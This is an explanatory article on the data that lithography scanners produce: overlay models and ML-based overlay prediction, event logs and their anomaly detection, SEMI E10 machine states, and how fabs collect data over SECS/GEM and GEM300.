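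Engineers summarise the errors on a wafer with a model. In a simple linear version, the error in the x direction at a point (x, y), measured from the wafer's centre, is:

dx = Tx + Mx·x − R·y

Here Tx is a shift of the whole pattern, Mx is its relative change in size along x, and R is a small rotation in radians. A matching equation, dy = Ty + My·y + R·x, gives the error in the y direction. Suppose Tx is 1 nanometre, Mx is 0.01 parts per million and R is zero. At a point 100 mm to the right of the centre, the change in size adds 1 nanometre to the shift, so dx is 2 nanometres. At 100 mm to the left, the shift and the change in size cancel, so dx is zero.

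Software does this calculation in reverse. It averages the errors at those two points, 2 nanometres and zero, to get a shift of 1 nanometre. It then divides the 2-nanometre difference by the 200 mm between the points to get a change in size of 0.01 parts per million. A real wafer has more marks than the model has parameters, so the software looks for the parameter values that fit best. The error left over at each mark is the residual. If a fab stores only the parameters, it loses the residuals, which may be the only sign of a local problem.

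Alignment uses the same kind of model, but the numbers mean something different. An alignment result of 0.01 parts per million means that the existing pattern is slightly larger than it should be. The scanner enlarges the new pattern to match, and if it matches perfectly, the size difference adds no overlay error. A large alignment correction is therefore not evidence of poor overlay.

Some distortion develops only after alignment, because EUV light heats the wafer and deforms it during exposure. *GPU Acceleration of Real-Time Control Loops* describes a feed-forward model that tracks the temperature through the whole wafer scan and calculates the deformation in the area under the slit. The correction therefore relies on a prediction rather than on a measurement of the heated wafer. An overlay measurement afterwards can show how accurate the prediction was.

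The scanner produces the alignment data, while the overlay data come from a measuring instrument such as ASML's YieldStar. The vendors' software can use the overlay results to correct the scanner's settings, so the settings may indirectly reflect earlier overlay. For example, if the shift setting for a product changes by 1 nanometre between two lots, the fab has probably measured an error in the opposite direction.

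### Predicting overlay from scanner data

Because the scanner collects data on every wafer but the overlay instrument measures only some, engineers have tried to estimate the missing overlay values from the scanner's data, a form of virtual metrology. They train a model on wafers that have both kinds of data, then use it to predict the overlay of the others.

Sources disagree about how many wafers are measured. Digital Engineering 24/7's *ASML Develops Predictive Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning* (2017) reports that most manufacturers measure overlay on only 24% of wafers, which would be 6 in a lot of 25. The 2026 patent application mentions one wafer in twenty, or 5%. Neither supports its figure with data, and the share surely varies with the fab and the layer.

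The 24% figure comes from an account of work by Emil Schmitt-Weaver, an engineer at ASML. He trained a neural network to predict YieldStar overlay measurements from TWINSCAN scanners' alignment data for the same wafers, using one group of data for training and another for testing. The network was a NARX, a type that predicts the next value in a series from earlier values and outside data, here the alignment measurements. He used Bayesian regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, to keep the network from fitting the training wafers too closely.

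Theeuwes, Kubis and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual overlay metrology for fault detection supported with integrated metrology*, tested the approach on production overlay data from the memory maker SK hynix. They propose that a fab measure a few wafers in each lot and use the network to estimate an overlay map for every wafer. Engineers could then measure wafers with unusual maps on a separate instrument, and rework them if the measurement confirmed the problem.

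According to MathWorks, the network identified systematic and random overlay errors that might otherwise have gone undetected, and ASML used the data to build a prototype of a real-time overlay controller. MathWorks, which sells the software ASML used, gives no prediction error in nanometres. Its account is good evidence that ASML could build such a system, but poor evidence of its accuracy.

A fab that stores these estimates would have overlay values for all 25 wafers in a lot even if an instrument had measured only a few. Its database would need to mark which values are predictions so that later readers don't mistake them for measurements.

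Alignment data can't capture every cause of overlay error, so researchers have also used other data to predict it. Wang, Brinster and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning modeling using process context and exposure data for overlay prediction*, combined data from exposure machines with each wafer's processing history. Reisi Gahrooei, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *A novel approach for fusion of heterogeneous sources of data*, instead predicted overlay from the wafer's shape before lithography. They treated the shape and the overlay as images and fitted a statistical model relating them. A scanner could use such a prediction to correct its exposure in advance.

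The 2026 patent application illustrates which scanner data a model can now use to predict overlay. The inputs include alignment, levelling and lens data. The lens data describe aberrations, or imaging faults, as a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials. The model can also use corrections based on the overlay of earlier lots, which help it account for the bias of a particular machine. These data come from different points on the wafer, so the software first places them on one evenly spaced grid. A convolutional neural network, a type common in image analysis, then predicts the overlay across the grid, and interpolation gives a value for any point in between.

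The application also proposes making two predictions for the same wafer, one mainly from alignment data and the other mainly from levelling data, and using both to find abnormal wafers. One of its claims includes a yield improvement of at least 1%, but this is not a test result, because a patent claim defines what the applicant wants to protect.

Jee reports much better accuracy in *Domain Knowledge-Driven Fusion Machine Learning for Overlay Prediction Enhancement*, a talk for the trade show SEMICON Korea. Jee heads SemiAI, which develops AI for chipmaking, and the work received funding from a 2025 government programme. SemiAI's model combines several sets of scanner and overlay data with features that process experts chose. The developers also trained it on synthetic data that imitate rare cases. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, and compared the model with XGBoost,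 a widely used method based on decision trees.

XGBoost accounted for about 43% of the variation in overlay (an R² of about 0.43), and its typical error was over 2 nanometres. The new model reached an R² of about 0.98, with an error below 0.2 nanometres. ASML aims for an overlay of about one nanometre on its best machines, so XGBoost's predictions would be nearly useless there and the new model's would be very useful.

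The two pairs of figures are not quite consistent, however. The unexplained share of the variation falls from 0.57 to 0.02, a factor of 28.5, so on the same test data the typical error should fall by the square root of that, about 5.3, from 2 nanometres to roughly 0.37. The figures may come from different data or use different definitions. The improvement is large either way, but the summary of the talk doesn't give the number of wafers or explain how the developers divided them between training and testing. If wafers from the same lot were in both groups, the test was easier than predicting a new lot would be.

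Predicting overlay for new lots is difficult because machines change. The patent application gives the example of maintenance, after which overlay can jump and a model trained on older data no longer fits. It proposes retraining part of the network on recent wafers. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), which covers chipmaking in general, also lists process drift as a continuing problem, along with the small number of measured wafers and the difficulty of making one model work on several machines. A fab that relies on predicted overlay must therefore keep measuring some wafers, both to retrain the model and to notice when it stops working.

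## What does a scanner record about its own condition?

A worn part, a repair or a software update can change how a scanner prints, so the machine also keeps records about itself. The most detailed is the event log, a time-stamped list of actions, warnings and errors. ASML uses this log to work out what a machine was doing during each hour of the day. Other records cover sensor readings, calibration and test results, settings, parts and software versions.

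### Event logs

*Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in ASML Event Log Using Attentional LSTM Network* (Shi, 2019), a Delft master's thesis, gives an example of a single event. The event comes from DevBench, a simulated TWINSCAN that ASML uses to test its software because tests on a real machine cost too much and are riskier.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 24 July 2019, 21:13:23.8095 |
| Machine | FW40 |
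| Software release | 9.9.9.d |
| Process | FTDS, number 26659 |
| Source file | FTCI.c |
| Severity | System error |
| Event code | FT-0114 |
| Description | Some database tables were still open, and FTDS closed them |

The first two characters of the code identify the group of software components that produced the event. Although this event is labelled "error", Shi put its code on a list of events to ignore after consulting an expert at ASML. Most logged errors are harmless and also appear in successful tests. Some come from inaccuracies in the simulation. The software recovers from others automatically and then logs another event to cancel the error. The number of errors in a log is therefore a poor measure of a machine's health.

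Events from different processes may also appear in the wrong order, because several processes run at once and the logging system doesn't always keep up. The logs average about 60,000 events, and the three tests whose durations Shi lists each took about three hours, which works out at five or six events a second.

Logs from production machines contain similar entries. Liu (2022), in *Pattern Mining Enabled Scanner Event-based Quantitative Analysis of Lithography Scanner Productivity Performance*, used a table from ASML's internal cloud database with 2.67 million events over 5,659 lots, or about 470 per lot. Each row has an equipment number, a time to the nearest second, an event code and two descriptions, one for users and one for developers. There are more than 12,000 codes, too many for any one expert to know. The table has no column for the lot, so Liu matched events to lots using a second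 table of lot start and end times. Some relevant events were missing from the event table, so the full log must have more than 470 events per lot.

The logging systems in Canon's machines can monitor every movement in the tool, according to Sugiyama, Yoshimura and colleagues (2021) in *Lithography tool improvement at productivity and performance with data analysis*. Canon's monitoring software, which runs on separate servers, keeps its data for three months as standard, according to Canon's *Service for Semiconductor Lithography Equipment*.

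### Finding the cause of a failure

When a test fails, an engineer has to find the few events that matter among tens of thousands. Shi trained a neural network to do this, using 468 logs from successful runs of one large test and 29 from failed runs, though a later chapter of the thesis counts 497 successful logs. Shi reduced each event to its code and removed duplicates, repeated loops and known irrelevant events, which shortened the average log from 60,000 events to 20,000.

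The network was an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Shi trained it only on successful runs. In the best version, it learned to predict the last event in a window of 64 from the others. It was right 95.9% of the time on logs held back from training, compared with 95.3% for DeepLog, an earlier method. An added attention layer showed which earlier events had most influenced each prediction.

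Shi then looked for events that the network had considered very unlikely. The score for each event compares the probability of the network's top prediction with the probability it gave to the event that really happened:

score = ln(p_predicted / p_actual)

If the prediction was right, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero. Shi flagged events that scored above 11.19, which means the network had assigned the predicted event more than about 73,000 times the probability of the event that occurred.

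Four of the failed logs were too short to analyse. In the other 25, the network flagged 256 events, about ten per log, and an ASML expert judged 187 of them (73%) relevant to the failure. One flagged event was a communication error. The network's attention layer gave the most weight to a lost connection three events earlier, which had caused the error.

Ten events are much quicker to review than 60,000. But nobody had marked the true causes in the logs beforehand, so the 73% doesn't measure how many important events the network missed. Shi also used the failed logs to help choose the threshold, so the method might do worse on new ones. A simulator is useful for finding software faults, but not for learning what a worn bearing or a dirty sensor looks like in a log.

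### Sensor traces and calibration

A sensor trace is a series of readings over time, unlike an event, which marks a single moment. *Method for Decision Making in a Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, an ASML patent application (Hubaux, Beckers and colleagues, 2022), describes traces that include reticle alignment values and temperatures from the wafer table. The software it describes uses known physics to calculate how a value should change, then subtracts the predicted change from the readings. A large drift can therefore be normal if it matches the prediction. When the remaining difference is too large, the software can recommend that the fab inspect or rework the wafer.

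ASML says its machines and measuring systems produce several terabytes of data a day, but doesn't specify whether this is for one machine or all of them. Many sensors react to the same fault, so it is hard to tell the cause from its effects. Van Hertum's *An automated root-cause diagnostics tool by embedding ASML expertise* describes software that first finds unusual readings and then uses experts' knowledge of the machine to suggest what caused them.

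Scanners also drift as parts age, and regular calibration compensates for this. A project description from TU Delft describes a control loop that corrects a scanner's "baseline constants" to within a nanometre or less, using separate measurements. One bad measurement could push a constant the wrong way, so the software has to remove outliers first. If a fab kept the old constants, it would have a record of the machine's drift, although a sudden jump could come from a failing part or a deliberate change.

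### Test results and an auctioned scanner

ASML calibrates and tests each scanner in its factory for several weeks, takes it apart for shipping and repeats some of the tests at the customer's site. *Process Mining Applied to the Test Process of Wafer Steppers in ASML*, by Rozinat, de Jong and colleagues, analyses the factory logs of 24 machines. Each line contains only a machine number, a start time, an end time and a four-letter test code. The logs cover about 77,500 test runs with 360 different codes. ASML's list of the tests in each stage assigns only 135 of the codes to a single stage. Another 49 belong to several stages and 176 to none, mostly because engineers run extra tests to diagnose a failure.

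Similar codes appear in HGP Auction's performance summary of the used ASML 1250B. This model prints with 193-nanometre light on 200 or 300 mm wafers, according to Moov's *TWINSCAN XT:1250B*. The summary compares test results with the machine's specification:

| Test | Limit | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | Over 1,000 mW | 1,023 mW | 9 September 2012 |
| Dose system performance | Under 1.4% | 1.343% | 9 September 2012 |
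| Overlay, same machine for both layers | Under 8 nm | 4.5 and 3.3 nm | 16 January 2005 |
| Overlay, matched to another machine | Under 14 nm | 3.5 and 2.9 nm | 14 September 2012 |
| Accuracy of the stage's position grid | Under 7 nm | 8.5 nm | 26 February 2007 |
| Image plane deviation (a focus error) | Under 55 nm | 207 nm | 4 April 2012 |
| Throughput | Over 150 wafers an hour | No recent data | |
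| Reticle exchange time | Under 13 seconds | No recent data | |
| Lot overhead (time between lots) | Under 13 seconds | No recent data | |

Light intensity and dose only just passed. The focus result is nearly four times the limit, but according to a comment it may be unreliable because the test used only one of the two wafer tables. According to another comment, the stage repeatability of exactly 0.0 nanometres is doubtful. The lens results are also odd, because the total aberration is 0.16 nanometres but one of its components, spherical aberration, is 0.23. A total calculated in the usual way can't be smaller than one of its parts.

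Many of the results date from 8 to 14 September 2012, and comments on missing tests mention a shutdown, so someone probably tested the machine shortly before switching it off. The dates are good evidence that the scanner was working that week, but they don't help estimate how much it produced in the previous seven years. A throughput result would not have helped much either, since it measures the speed a machine can reach, not the hours it worked.

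### Parts, settings and software

Sellers of used scanners also publish some configuration data. Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1700Fi* lists one machine's software version (5.1.0), laser model, lens measurements and remaining laser lifetime (90.5%).

A record of parts can be incomplete even for a part as large as a wafer table. When a table wears out, the fab replaces it, and ASML infers the replacement from the diagnostic tests that normally follow. ASML can miss the change on older XT machines that don't use immersion, because customers may buy the table from another supplier or follow a different procedure (Nijenhuis, 2025, *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*). Nijenhuis made the inference more accurate by using productivity data as well as the diagnostic tests, but had only 64 confirmed replacements to work with.

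Some parts wear out with use more than with age. SEMI's E10 standard on equipment reliability now lets companies measure failures against the work a part has done. Sun, in *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability*, gives the pulse count of an exposure tool's laser as an example. A pulse count kept for maintenance also shows how much the scanner has been used. But the count could restart from zero if the fab replaced the laser, so it is only meaningful alongside the parts record.

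### Machine states

SEMI first published E10 in 1986. The standard divides all of a machine's time into six states that cannot overlap:

- Productive: the machine is doing its normal work.
- Standby: it is ready to work but has nothing to do.
- Engineering: it is in working order, but engineers are using it for experiments.
- Scheduled downtime: it is unavailable because of planned work, such as maintenance.
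- Unscheduled downtime: it has failed, and stays in this state until someone repairs it.
- Non-scheduled time: the fab had not planned to use it, for example during a holiday.

Companies can add their own sub-states within these six. E10 also gives buyers and suppliers a common basis for negotiating purchase and service terms, according to Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification for Definition and Measurement*.

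ASML's State Model follows E10. According to ASML's *Data Science Internship*, a 2026 job notice, software interprets the event log as a series of tasks and assigns a state to each period. People then correct these states, a step ASML calls reconciliation, and the company uses the corrected states for reports, performance figures and contracts. The corrections take a lot of manual work and delay the final figures. ASML wanted the intern to find out whether machine learning could reduce the number of corrections, using the corrected states as the right answers.

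ASML gives three reasons for the errors. Some sequences of tasks are ambiguous, the software can only partly interpret test activities, and people record the purpose of their work in logbooks that the event log doesn't include. An engineer who exposes 25 wafers to try out a new recipe may produce much the same events as an operator who exposes 25 wafers for sale.

Gaps in a log are just as ambiguous. In a sample log from Rozinat and colleagues, a scanner finishes one test at 17:59 and starts the next at 7:15 the following morning, with no entries for the 13 hours in between. Manual assembly and calibration are not recorded in these logs, so they look like idle time, as do waiting for parts, diagnosing a problem, and an inexperienced operator reading the instructions.

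### One day in the life of an invented scanner

The effect on the figures can be large. Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model*, part of the documentation for a manufacturing execution system, describes a simple automatic rule. A busy machine counts as productive, an idle one as standby, and a blocked one as in unscheduled downtime. The table applies this rule to an invented day, assuming the machine reports a blocked state during both maintenance and repair. ASML's State Model is more elaborate but can produce the same kinds of error.

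| State | What happened | True hours | Hours under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | Exposed production lots | 15 | 17 |
| Standby | Waited for the next lot | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Engineering | Exposed wafers to test a recipe | 2 | 0 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned cleaning and calibration | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repair of a wafer-handling robot | 1 | 2.5 |
| Non-scheduled | No staff to run the machine | 2 | 0 |
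| Total | | 24 | 24 |

Availability is the share of time in which the machine was fit for use. Here that includes the productive, standby and engineering hours, which total 19.5 of 24, or 81%. The simple rule gives 21.5 of 24, or 90%. It also gives two and a half times the actual unscheduled downtime, which could matter a good deal if a service contract penalised the vendor for breakdowns.

Even when the machine's states are recorded correctly, its availability can be calculated in more than one way. Robinson, in *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*, found that fabs want different versions for different purposes. Maintenance teams prefer to leave out non-scheduled time, because they don't decide when the fab uses the machine. That gives 19.5 of 22 scheduled hours, or 89%. Production managers can't use the machine while engineers have it, so they may also exclude engineering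 from the time available. That leaves 17.5 hours, which is 80% of the scheduled hours or 73% of the full day.

The people who assign the states can have their own reasons for their choices. Robinson reports that some fabs mark a machine's broken chamber as "non-scheduled" when production can't spare the whole machine for a repair, so that the delay doesn't count against the maintenance team. A corrected state is better evidence of purpose than the raw log, but it can also reflect an agreement about who is responsible.

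An estimate of production from these records should start with the 15 productive hours, not availability. At an assumed 200 wafers an hour, those 15 hours give 3,000 exposure passes. The simple rule's 17 hours would give 3,400, but the extra 400 would be test wafers.

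## How does the fab collect scanner data over SECS/GEM?

The fab's host computer collects scanner data over SECS/GEM, a group of SEMI standards that also carries the host's commands to the machine. The oldest of these standards date from the 1980s, and chip factories still use them to run their machines. The host receives only part of what a scanner records, and it must ask in advance for most of what it receives.

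### HSMS, SECS-II and GEM

SECS/GEM has three layers, which Cimetrix (2020), a company that sells software for these standards, compares to a telephone call. HSMS (SEMI E37), the phone line, carries messages over an ordinary computer network using the same basic protocols as the internet. SECS-II (E5), the language, defines the form of each message. GEM (E30), the subject of the call, defines which messages a machine must send in a given situation and how it must respond to the ones it receives.

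HSMS replaced SECS-I, which sent messages over a slow serial cable. Almost all semiconductor production lines now use HSMS, according to Sakamoto's *Introduction to SEMI's Communication Standards*.

SECS-II sorts messages by subject into numbered streams, and each message in a stream has a function number. For example, S1F3 (stream 1, function 3) requests the current values of certain variables. Messages that open an exchange have odd function numbers, and the reply has the next even number, so the values come back in an S1F4. The standard defines many messages, and any one machine supports only some of them. Vendors and fabs can also add their own messages, which an outsider couldn't interpret without their documents.

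SECS-II does not specify when a machine should use each message, so SEMI added GEM in the 1990s to define this. In Sakamoto's example, a machine reports that a wafer has arrived, and the host sends the processing conditions and the instruction to start. GEM regulates only the machine's side of such an exchange. The host may begin any exchange at any time, and the fab decides how the host behaves.

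### What the host can request

Cimetrix's *SECS/GEM series* (2018), a set of articles by several of the company's staff, describes the kinds of data a machine can offer and how a host obtains them. Seven terms cover most of it:

- Status variable: a value that is valid at any time, such as a temperature.
- Data variable: a value that belongs to an event and is only sure to be valid when that event occurs, such as the name of the lot that has just finished.
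- Equipment constant: a setting that the host can read and change, such as the format of the machine's timestamps.
- Collection event: an occurrence on the machine that the host can subscribe to, such as the arrival of a wafer.
- Report: a list of variables that the machine sends together.
- Alarm: a notice of an abnormal situation that may endanger people, the machine or the wafers.
- Trace: a series of status variable readings taken at regular intervals.

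The host can request status variables and equipment constants whenever it needs them. If it sends an S1F3 message with an empty list, the machine returns every status variable. If it sends an S1F1, the machine returns its model and software version. But data variables arrive only in a report attached to an event. If nobody has subscribed to the event that marks the end of a lot, the host may be unable to recover that lot's data variables later.

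GEM defines an alarm much more narrowly than ASML's event logs define an error. Most of the logged errors are harmless, so a host's list of alarms can't replace the event log. The standard alarm message also can't include details such as the lot or wafer. To make up for this, GEM requires two collection events for every alarm, one when it starts and one when it clears, and the host can attach reports to both.

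To start a trace, the host sends an S2F23 message that lists the status variables, the time between samples, the total number of samples and the number to send at once. To follow a wafer table's temperature for an hour, for example, the host could request 720 samples, one every 5 seconds, in groups of 12. The machine would then send one group a minute, each in an S6F1 message.

### A message about a finished lot

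Suppose a host needs a record of every lot a scanner finishes. It can set this up with four messages. The numbers and names in this example are invented.

1. The host sends S1F23 to request a list of the machine's events and the data variables that belong to each. The reply shows that event 5021, "lot finished", has variables 2001 (lot), 2002 (recipe), 2003 (reticle) and 2004 (number of wafers).
2. It sends S2F33 to define report 40, which consists of variable 1001 (the machine's clock, a status variable) followed by 2001 to 2004.
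3. It sends S2F35 to link report 40 to event 5021.
4. It sends S2F37 to enable event 5021.

The machine keeps these instructions even if someone restarts it. From then on, it sends an S6F11 message whenever a lot finishes:

```
S6F11 W
<L [3]
  <U4 88213>
  <U4 5021>
  <L [1]
    <L [2]
      <U4 40>
      <L [5]
        <A "2026-11-05T14:32:07.4">
        <A "L7731">
        <A "M7-VIA2">
        <A "R20417B">
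        <U2 23>
      >
    >
  >
>.
```

The layout follows a sample message in the documentation of secsgem, an open-source programming library for SECS/GEM. L marks a list and the number of items in it, A marks text, U4 marks a whole number stored in four bytes, and U2 marks one stored in two bytes.

| Item | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S6F11 W | An event message; W means that the sender expects a reply |
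| L [3] | The message has three parts: an identifying number, an event and a list of reports |
| 88213 | The identifying number |
| 5021 | The event, "lot finished" |
| L [1] | One report follows |
| L [2] | The report consists of its number and its values |
| 40 | The number of the report |
| L [5] | Five values follow, in the order the host chose in S2F33 |
| 2026-11-05T14:32:07.4 | The time on the machine's clock |
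| L7731 | The lot |
| M7-VIA2 | The recipe |
| R20417B | The reticle |
| 23 | The number of wafers |

The message is sent over the network as about 90 bytes of binary data, without labels. Someone reading an archived copy would need the host's report definition to learn that the fourth value is a reticle, and the vendor's manual to learn what "number of wafers" means. If the lot had 25 wafers and the scanner rejected 2 before exposure, the final value, 23, is probably the number of wafers exposed. Another vendor's variable might count the wafers loaded, in which case the message for the same lot would end in 25.

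GEM lets the host set the machine's clock with an S2F31 message, mainly so the fab can put events from different machines in the right order. A fab could therefore shift the timestamps in its own records, but they would then disagree with records from machines with other clocks.

### Wrong values and missing messages

A correctly formed message can still contain the wrong value. Suppose that on another scanner, the reticle variable belongs to the event "reticle loaded", not "lot finished". The host can still link the variable to "lot finished", and the machine won't report an error. Scanners may load the next lot's reticle before the last wafer of the current lot has left, so the message about the finished lot could list the next lot's reticle.

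SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2026) reports that fabs have had many automation errors of this general kind. It proposes that the machine still accept a doubtful link but include a warning in its reply to S2F35. SEMI's committee approved work on the change in July 2026. Until machines have such a check, anyone who relies on an archived value should compare the report definition with the list of valid variables that the machine returns for S1F23.

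The host may receive no messages about some lots. The machine sends event messages only while its control state is "online", so the host's archive may have gaps for periods when someone had switched the machine offline. A host can also disable every event with a single S2F37, or delete all its reports with a single S2F33. If the connection fails, a machine that supports spooling stores its messages, and the host can retrieve or delete them later. A gap in the messages is therefore weak evidence that the scanner was idle. The machine also counts wafer table movements and laser pulses for other reasons, and these counts would help to show whether it was running.

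### Copies of the recipe

The recipe name in the message doesn't prove which settings the scanner used. GEM's optional recipe management feature partly solves this problem by letting the host request the recipe itself with S7F5 and keep an approved copy. In the Cimetrix series, Bill Grey reports that fabs usually save the recipe with the process data, and that almost all semiconductor factories require recipe management.

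The machine must also send an event when an operator creates, edits or deletes a recipe. The event's data variables give the recipe's name and the kind of change. A fab could use these events and the saved copies to work out which version was on the machine when a given lot ran.

The vendor defines a recipe's content. In the simplest case, the whole recipe is sent as one block of text or binary data, up to about 16.8 megabytes. An outsider without the vendor's software could check whether two copies were identical, but perhaps couldn't read what dose either specified.

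### One lot through GEM300

Around 2000, fabs began to move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers. The new carriers were heavy enough that fabs planned for automatic transport from the start, and they wanted every machine to handle carriers and jobs in the same way. SEMI therefore extended GEM with GEM300, a group of standards that add rules for particular tasks. Most of the resulting data still reach the host as S6F11 messages like the one above. Under GEM300, the invented lot L7731 would proceed as follows.

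*The carrier arrives (E87).* An automatic vehicle puts the carrier on a load port. The machine reads the carrier's identifier and checks which slots contain wafers, and the host compares both with its own records. Under E87, processing can't begin until they match. In lithography the load port normally belongs to the track, so the track would send the E87 messages. Nikon Precision's list of scanner options fits this arrangement, since it describes the E87 function as support for the reject carrier and doesn't mention ordinary lots.

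*The host creates the jobs (E40 and E94).* A process job under E40 specifies a set of wafers and their recipe. It can also contain parameters that adjust the recipe, so a copy of the recipe may not include every setting the machine used. A control job under E94 covers one or more carriers and groups the process jobs for the wafers inside. If the fab wanted to expose the last five wafers of L7731 at a higher dose, it could create one control job with two process jobs, one for 20 wafers and one for 5, and a search for the lot's recipe would then return two results.

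*The reticle gets ready (E109).* E109 is the standard for reticles and their pods. Kontron AIS, which makes automation software, describes it as a combination of the carrier and wafer standards, applied to reticles. The host verifies the pod's identifier and contents. The machine then reports where the reticle is, the result of its particle inspection, how much it has been used and when the machine allocates it to a lot. *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*, from Cimetrix's parent company PDF Solutions, states that 300 mm fabs require E109 on all equipment with reticles.

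The allocation event links a reticle to a lot before exposure begins. This gives anyone matching patterns to wafers a second record of the pairing reported in the final S6F11 message. If the two records disagree, one possible reason is the faulty variable link described above.

*The wafers move through the machine (E90).* E90 requires the machine to keep a record for each wafer and for each place in it that can hold a wafer. For example, when wafer 7 moves from the measuring side to the exposure side, the machine can send an event with the wafer's identifier and new location. SEMI later extended the standard so that the fab can confirm each wafer's identity before processing. On a scanner, the identifier may still come from the track.

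The host can check the lot's total against the events for individual wafers. If those events show that 23 wafers finished processing and 2 left unprocessed, the number in the S6F11 message is correct, and the host also knows which two wafers the scanner rejected. However, the scanner's software produces both the total and the events, so the same fault could affect both. The track's messages are a better check because the track is a separate machine, often from another vendor.

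*The machine reports its own state (E116).* Throughout the lot, E116 events show whether the scanner is busy, idle or blocked, and the reason for any block. The standard is meant to work without input from an operator or the host, so the fab itself has to add the purpose of the work.

Finally, the control job closes, the carrier leaves and the host releases the lot for its next step. The host now has a history of the lot, wafers, recipe, reticle and times from the carrier's arrival to its departure, but GEM300 doesn't require the scanner to add its dose, focus or alignment readings.

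### What the standards require and what the vendor chooses

Every machine that complies with GEM must meet the standard's fundamental requirements, but GEM's additional capabilities are optional. A machine can comply without accepting remote commands or supporting recipe management, according to Cimetrix's *SECS/GEM Frequently Asked Questions*. There is no official certificate of compliance. Cimetrix's *Industry News, Trends and Technology, and Standards Updates* explains that the maker declares that its machine complies, and that the manual must include a statement marking which capabilities the machine has.

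In practice, the fabs enforce the standards. Their purchase contracts often require compliance (SEMI, 2025), and a machine has to pass the fab's tests before it goes into production. These tests can show that a machine sends its messages correctly, but they can't make a vendor offer a variable that isn't in the standard.

GEM requires a few variables, such as the clock, a list of enabled events and a list of active alarms. The GEM300 standards add others, including some for jobs and carriers. Beyond these, as Brian Rubow explains in the Cimetrix series, whoever builds the interface decides which events and variables it offers. A simple machine might offer 10 events and a complex one 5,000, and both can comply. One scanner might therefore report the average dose on each wafer while another reports only that the wafer is finished. A scanner can also log data internally that its GEM interface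 doesn't offer at all.

A fab that needs a missing event can ask the vendor to add it, and the vendor then has to upgrade the interface software at the factory. Two scanners of the same model could therefore report different events if one customer had asked for more.

The standards also change between editions. In October 2025, SEMI's committee passed corrections to the variables in E30, E40 and E87, according to the *Information & Control NA TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (SEMI, 2025). A scanner from 2015 follows older definitions unless someone has updated it. SEMI's E172 standard defines a file format for describing a machine's variables in a form that software can read. If a fab kept such a file for each software version, it could still interpret its stored messages years later.

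### Public documents from the scanner makers

Neither ASML nor Nikon appears to have published an interface manual for a scanner. Anyone can buy the standards from SEMI, which charges non-members $369 for E37 and $187 for E109. But the standards don't contain a vendor's own variables, so it isn't possible to compile a public list of what an ASML or Nikon scanner can report to its host.

Nikon's list of scanner options provides the most detail. An older product, the GEM Online Control System, supports SECS-I, SECS-II, GEM and HSMS, and lets the customer's host automate and control the machine. For scanners with newer main software, Nikon offers OCSW, which covers process jobs, wafer tracking, carriers and reticles. OCSW is available for all eight models in Nikon's table of immersion scanners, from the S610C to the S636E. Nikon's short description of OCSW doesn't mention control jobs (E94)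 or performance tracking (E116), but the scanners may still support them.

Nikon lists this software as an option, so a used Nikon scanner might not have it. The same may be true of old ASML machines. HGP Auction (2006) published a configuration sheet for a used ASML 1250B that lists "SECS Remote Stepper Control" with its own part number and describes it as automatic downloading of jobs. Many other entries on the sheet have the abbreviation STD instead, presumably for "standard". If ASML did sell the function separately, a fab could have run the machine without it by entering jobs by hand, and no host would have had a record of the lots.

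The best public evidence for ASML's newer machines is *From Nuts to Nodes, along the game trail*, a set of slides by Sytsma (2022), an ASML director. ASML tests its TWINSCAN software against a "virtual fab", a simulation that replaces the customer's manufacturing execution system. The software and the simulation communicate over an "industry standard interface". The slides don't name this interface, but it is very probably SECS/GEM, since 300 mm fabs demand it. ASML can also simulate all of a customer's machines in a fab, to test the software with that customer's way of working.

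The published evidence for Canon is Mouri's patent, which describes the kind of exchange between host and stepper that GEM regulates. But a patent can't show which variables a Canon machine offers.

Vendors do publish such documents for simpler equipment. A manual for the Nikon NWL860, which loads wafers onto a microscope, is available online. It lists the machine's SECS messages and explains how the machine uses them. A scanner's manual would presumably have the same kind of content, but far more of it.

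### The limits of SECS/GEM

The common version of HSMS links one host to one machine, so other programs in the fab usually have to get their data from the host or from a system that shares it. The one-host limit is partly a matter of custom, since Cimetrix sells software that lets several hosts connect to one machine, each through its own network port. Another computer can also sit between the host and the machine, as in one Nikon option, where corrections for each wafer reach the scanner through a "Machine Controller". An inspector who wanted scanner data over SECS/GEM would usually have to get them from a computer the fab controls.

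The low data collection rate is a more serious limit for engineers. SECS/GEM works well for events, which are small. SEMI estimates that machines in a very large fab produce 75,000 or more wafer movement events a minute. At 90 bytes each, that is only about 110 kilobytes a second for the whole fab. Sensor readings are much harder to handle. Derek Lindsey writes in the Cimetrix series that many machines can sample a trace up to ten times a second. A scanner exposes a field in roughly a tenth of a second, so a trace at that rate would contain about one reading per field.

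The message format would allow a scanner to send more data. The 12.5 million pulse readings from an EUV lot of 25 wafers would take up 50 megabytes at four bytes each. SECS-II limits a single array to about 16.8 megabytes but a whole message to about 4.3 gigabytes, so three arrays in one message would be enough. But the vendor would have to offer the data, and the computers at both ends would have to process them. Rubow warns that a report as large as 10 megabytes affects performance. Fabs that want detailed sensor data therefore tend to use EDA, a separate channel that SEMI designed for the purpose.

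Changing what the host collects can also take a long time. In the example above, the host needed only S2F33, S2F35 and S2F37 to set up a new report. But most fabs also control their machines through this interface, and a mistake could stop production, so they review every change carefully. Cimetrix's *EDA/Interface A and SECS/GEM* puts the delay at several weeks or more. Cimetrix sells EDA software, so it has a reason to stress the older system's weaknesses, but the explanation is plausible. A fab's archive therefore depends on what engineers chose to collect before they knew what questions would come up.

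According to the same page, a machine may have thousands of numbered variables in a flat list, with nothing to show which part of the machine each belongs to. Engineers have to work this out from the vendor's documentation, and chipmakers have complained that vendors often don't keep the documentation up to date.

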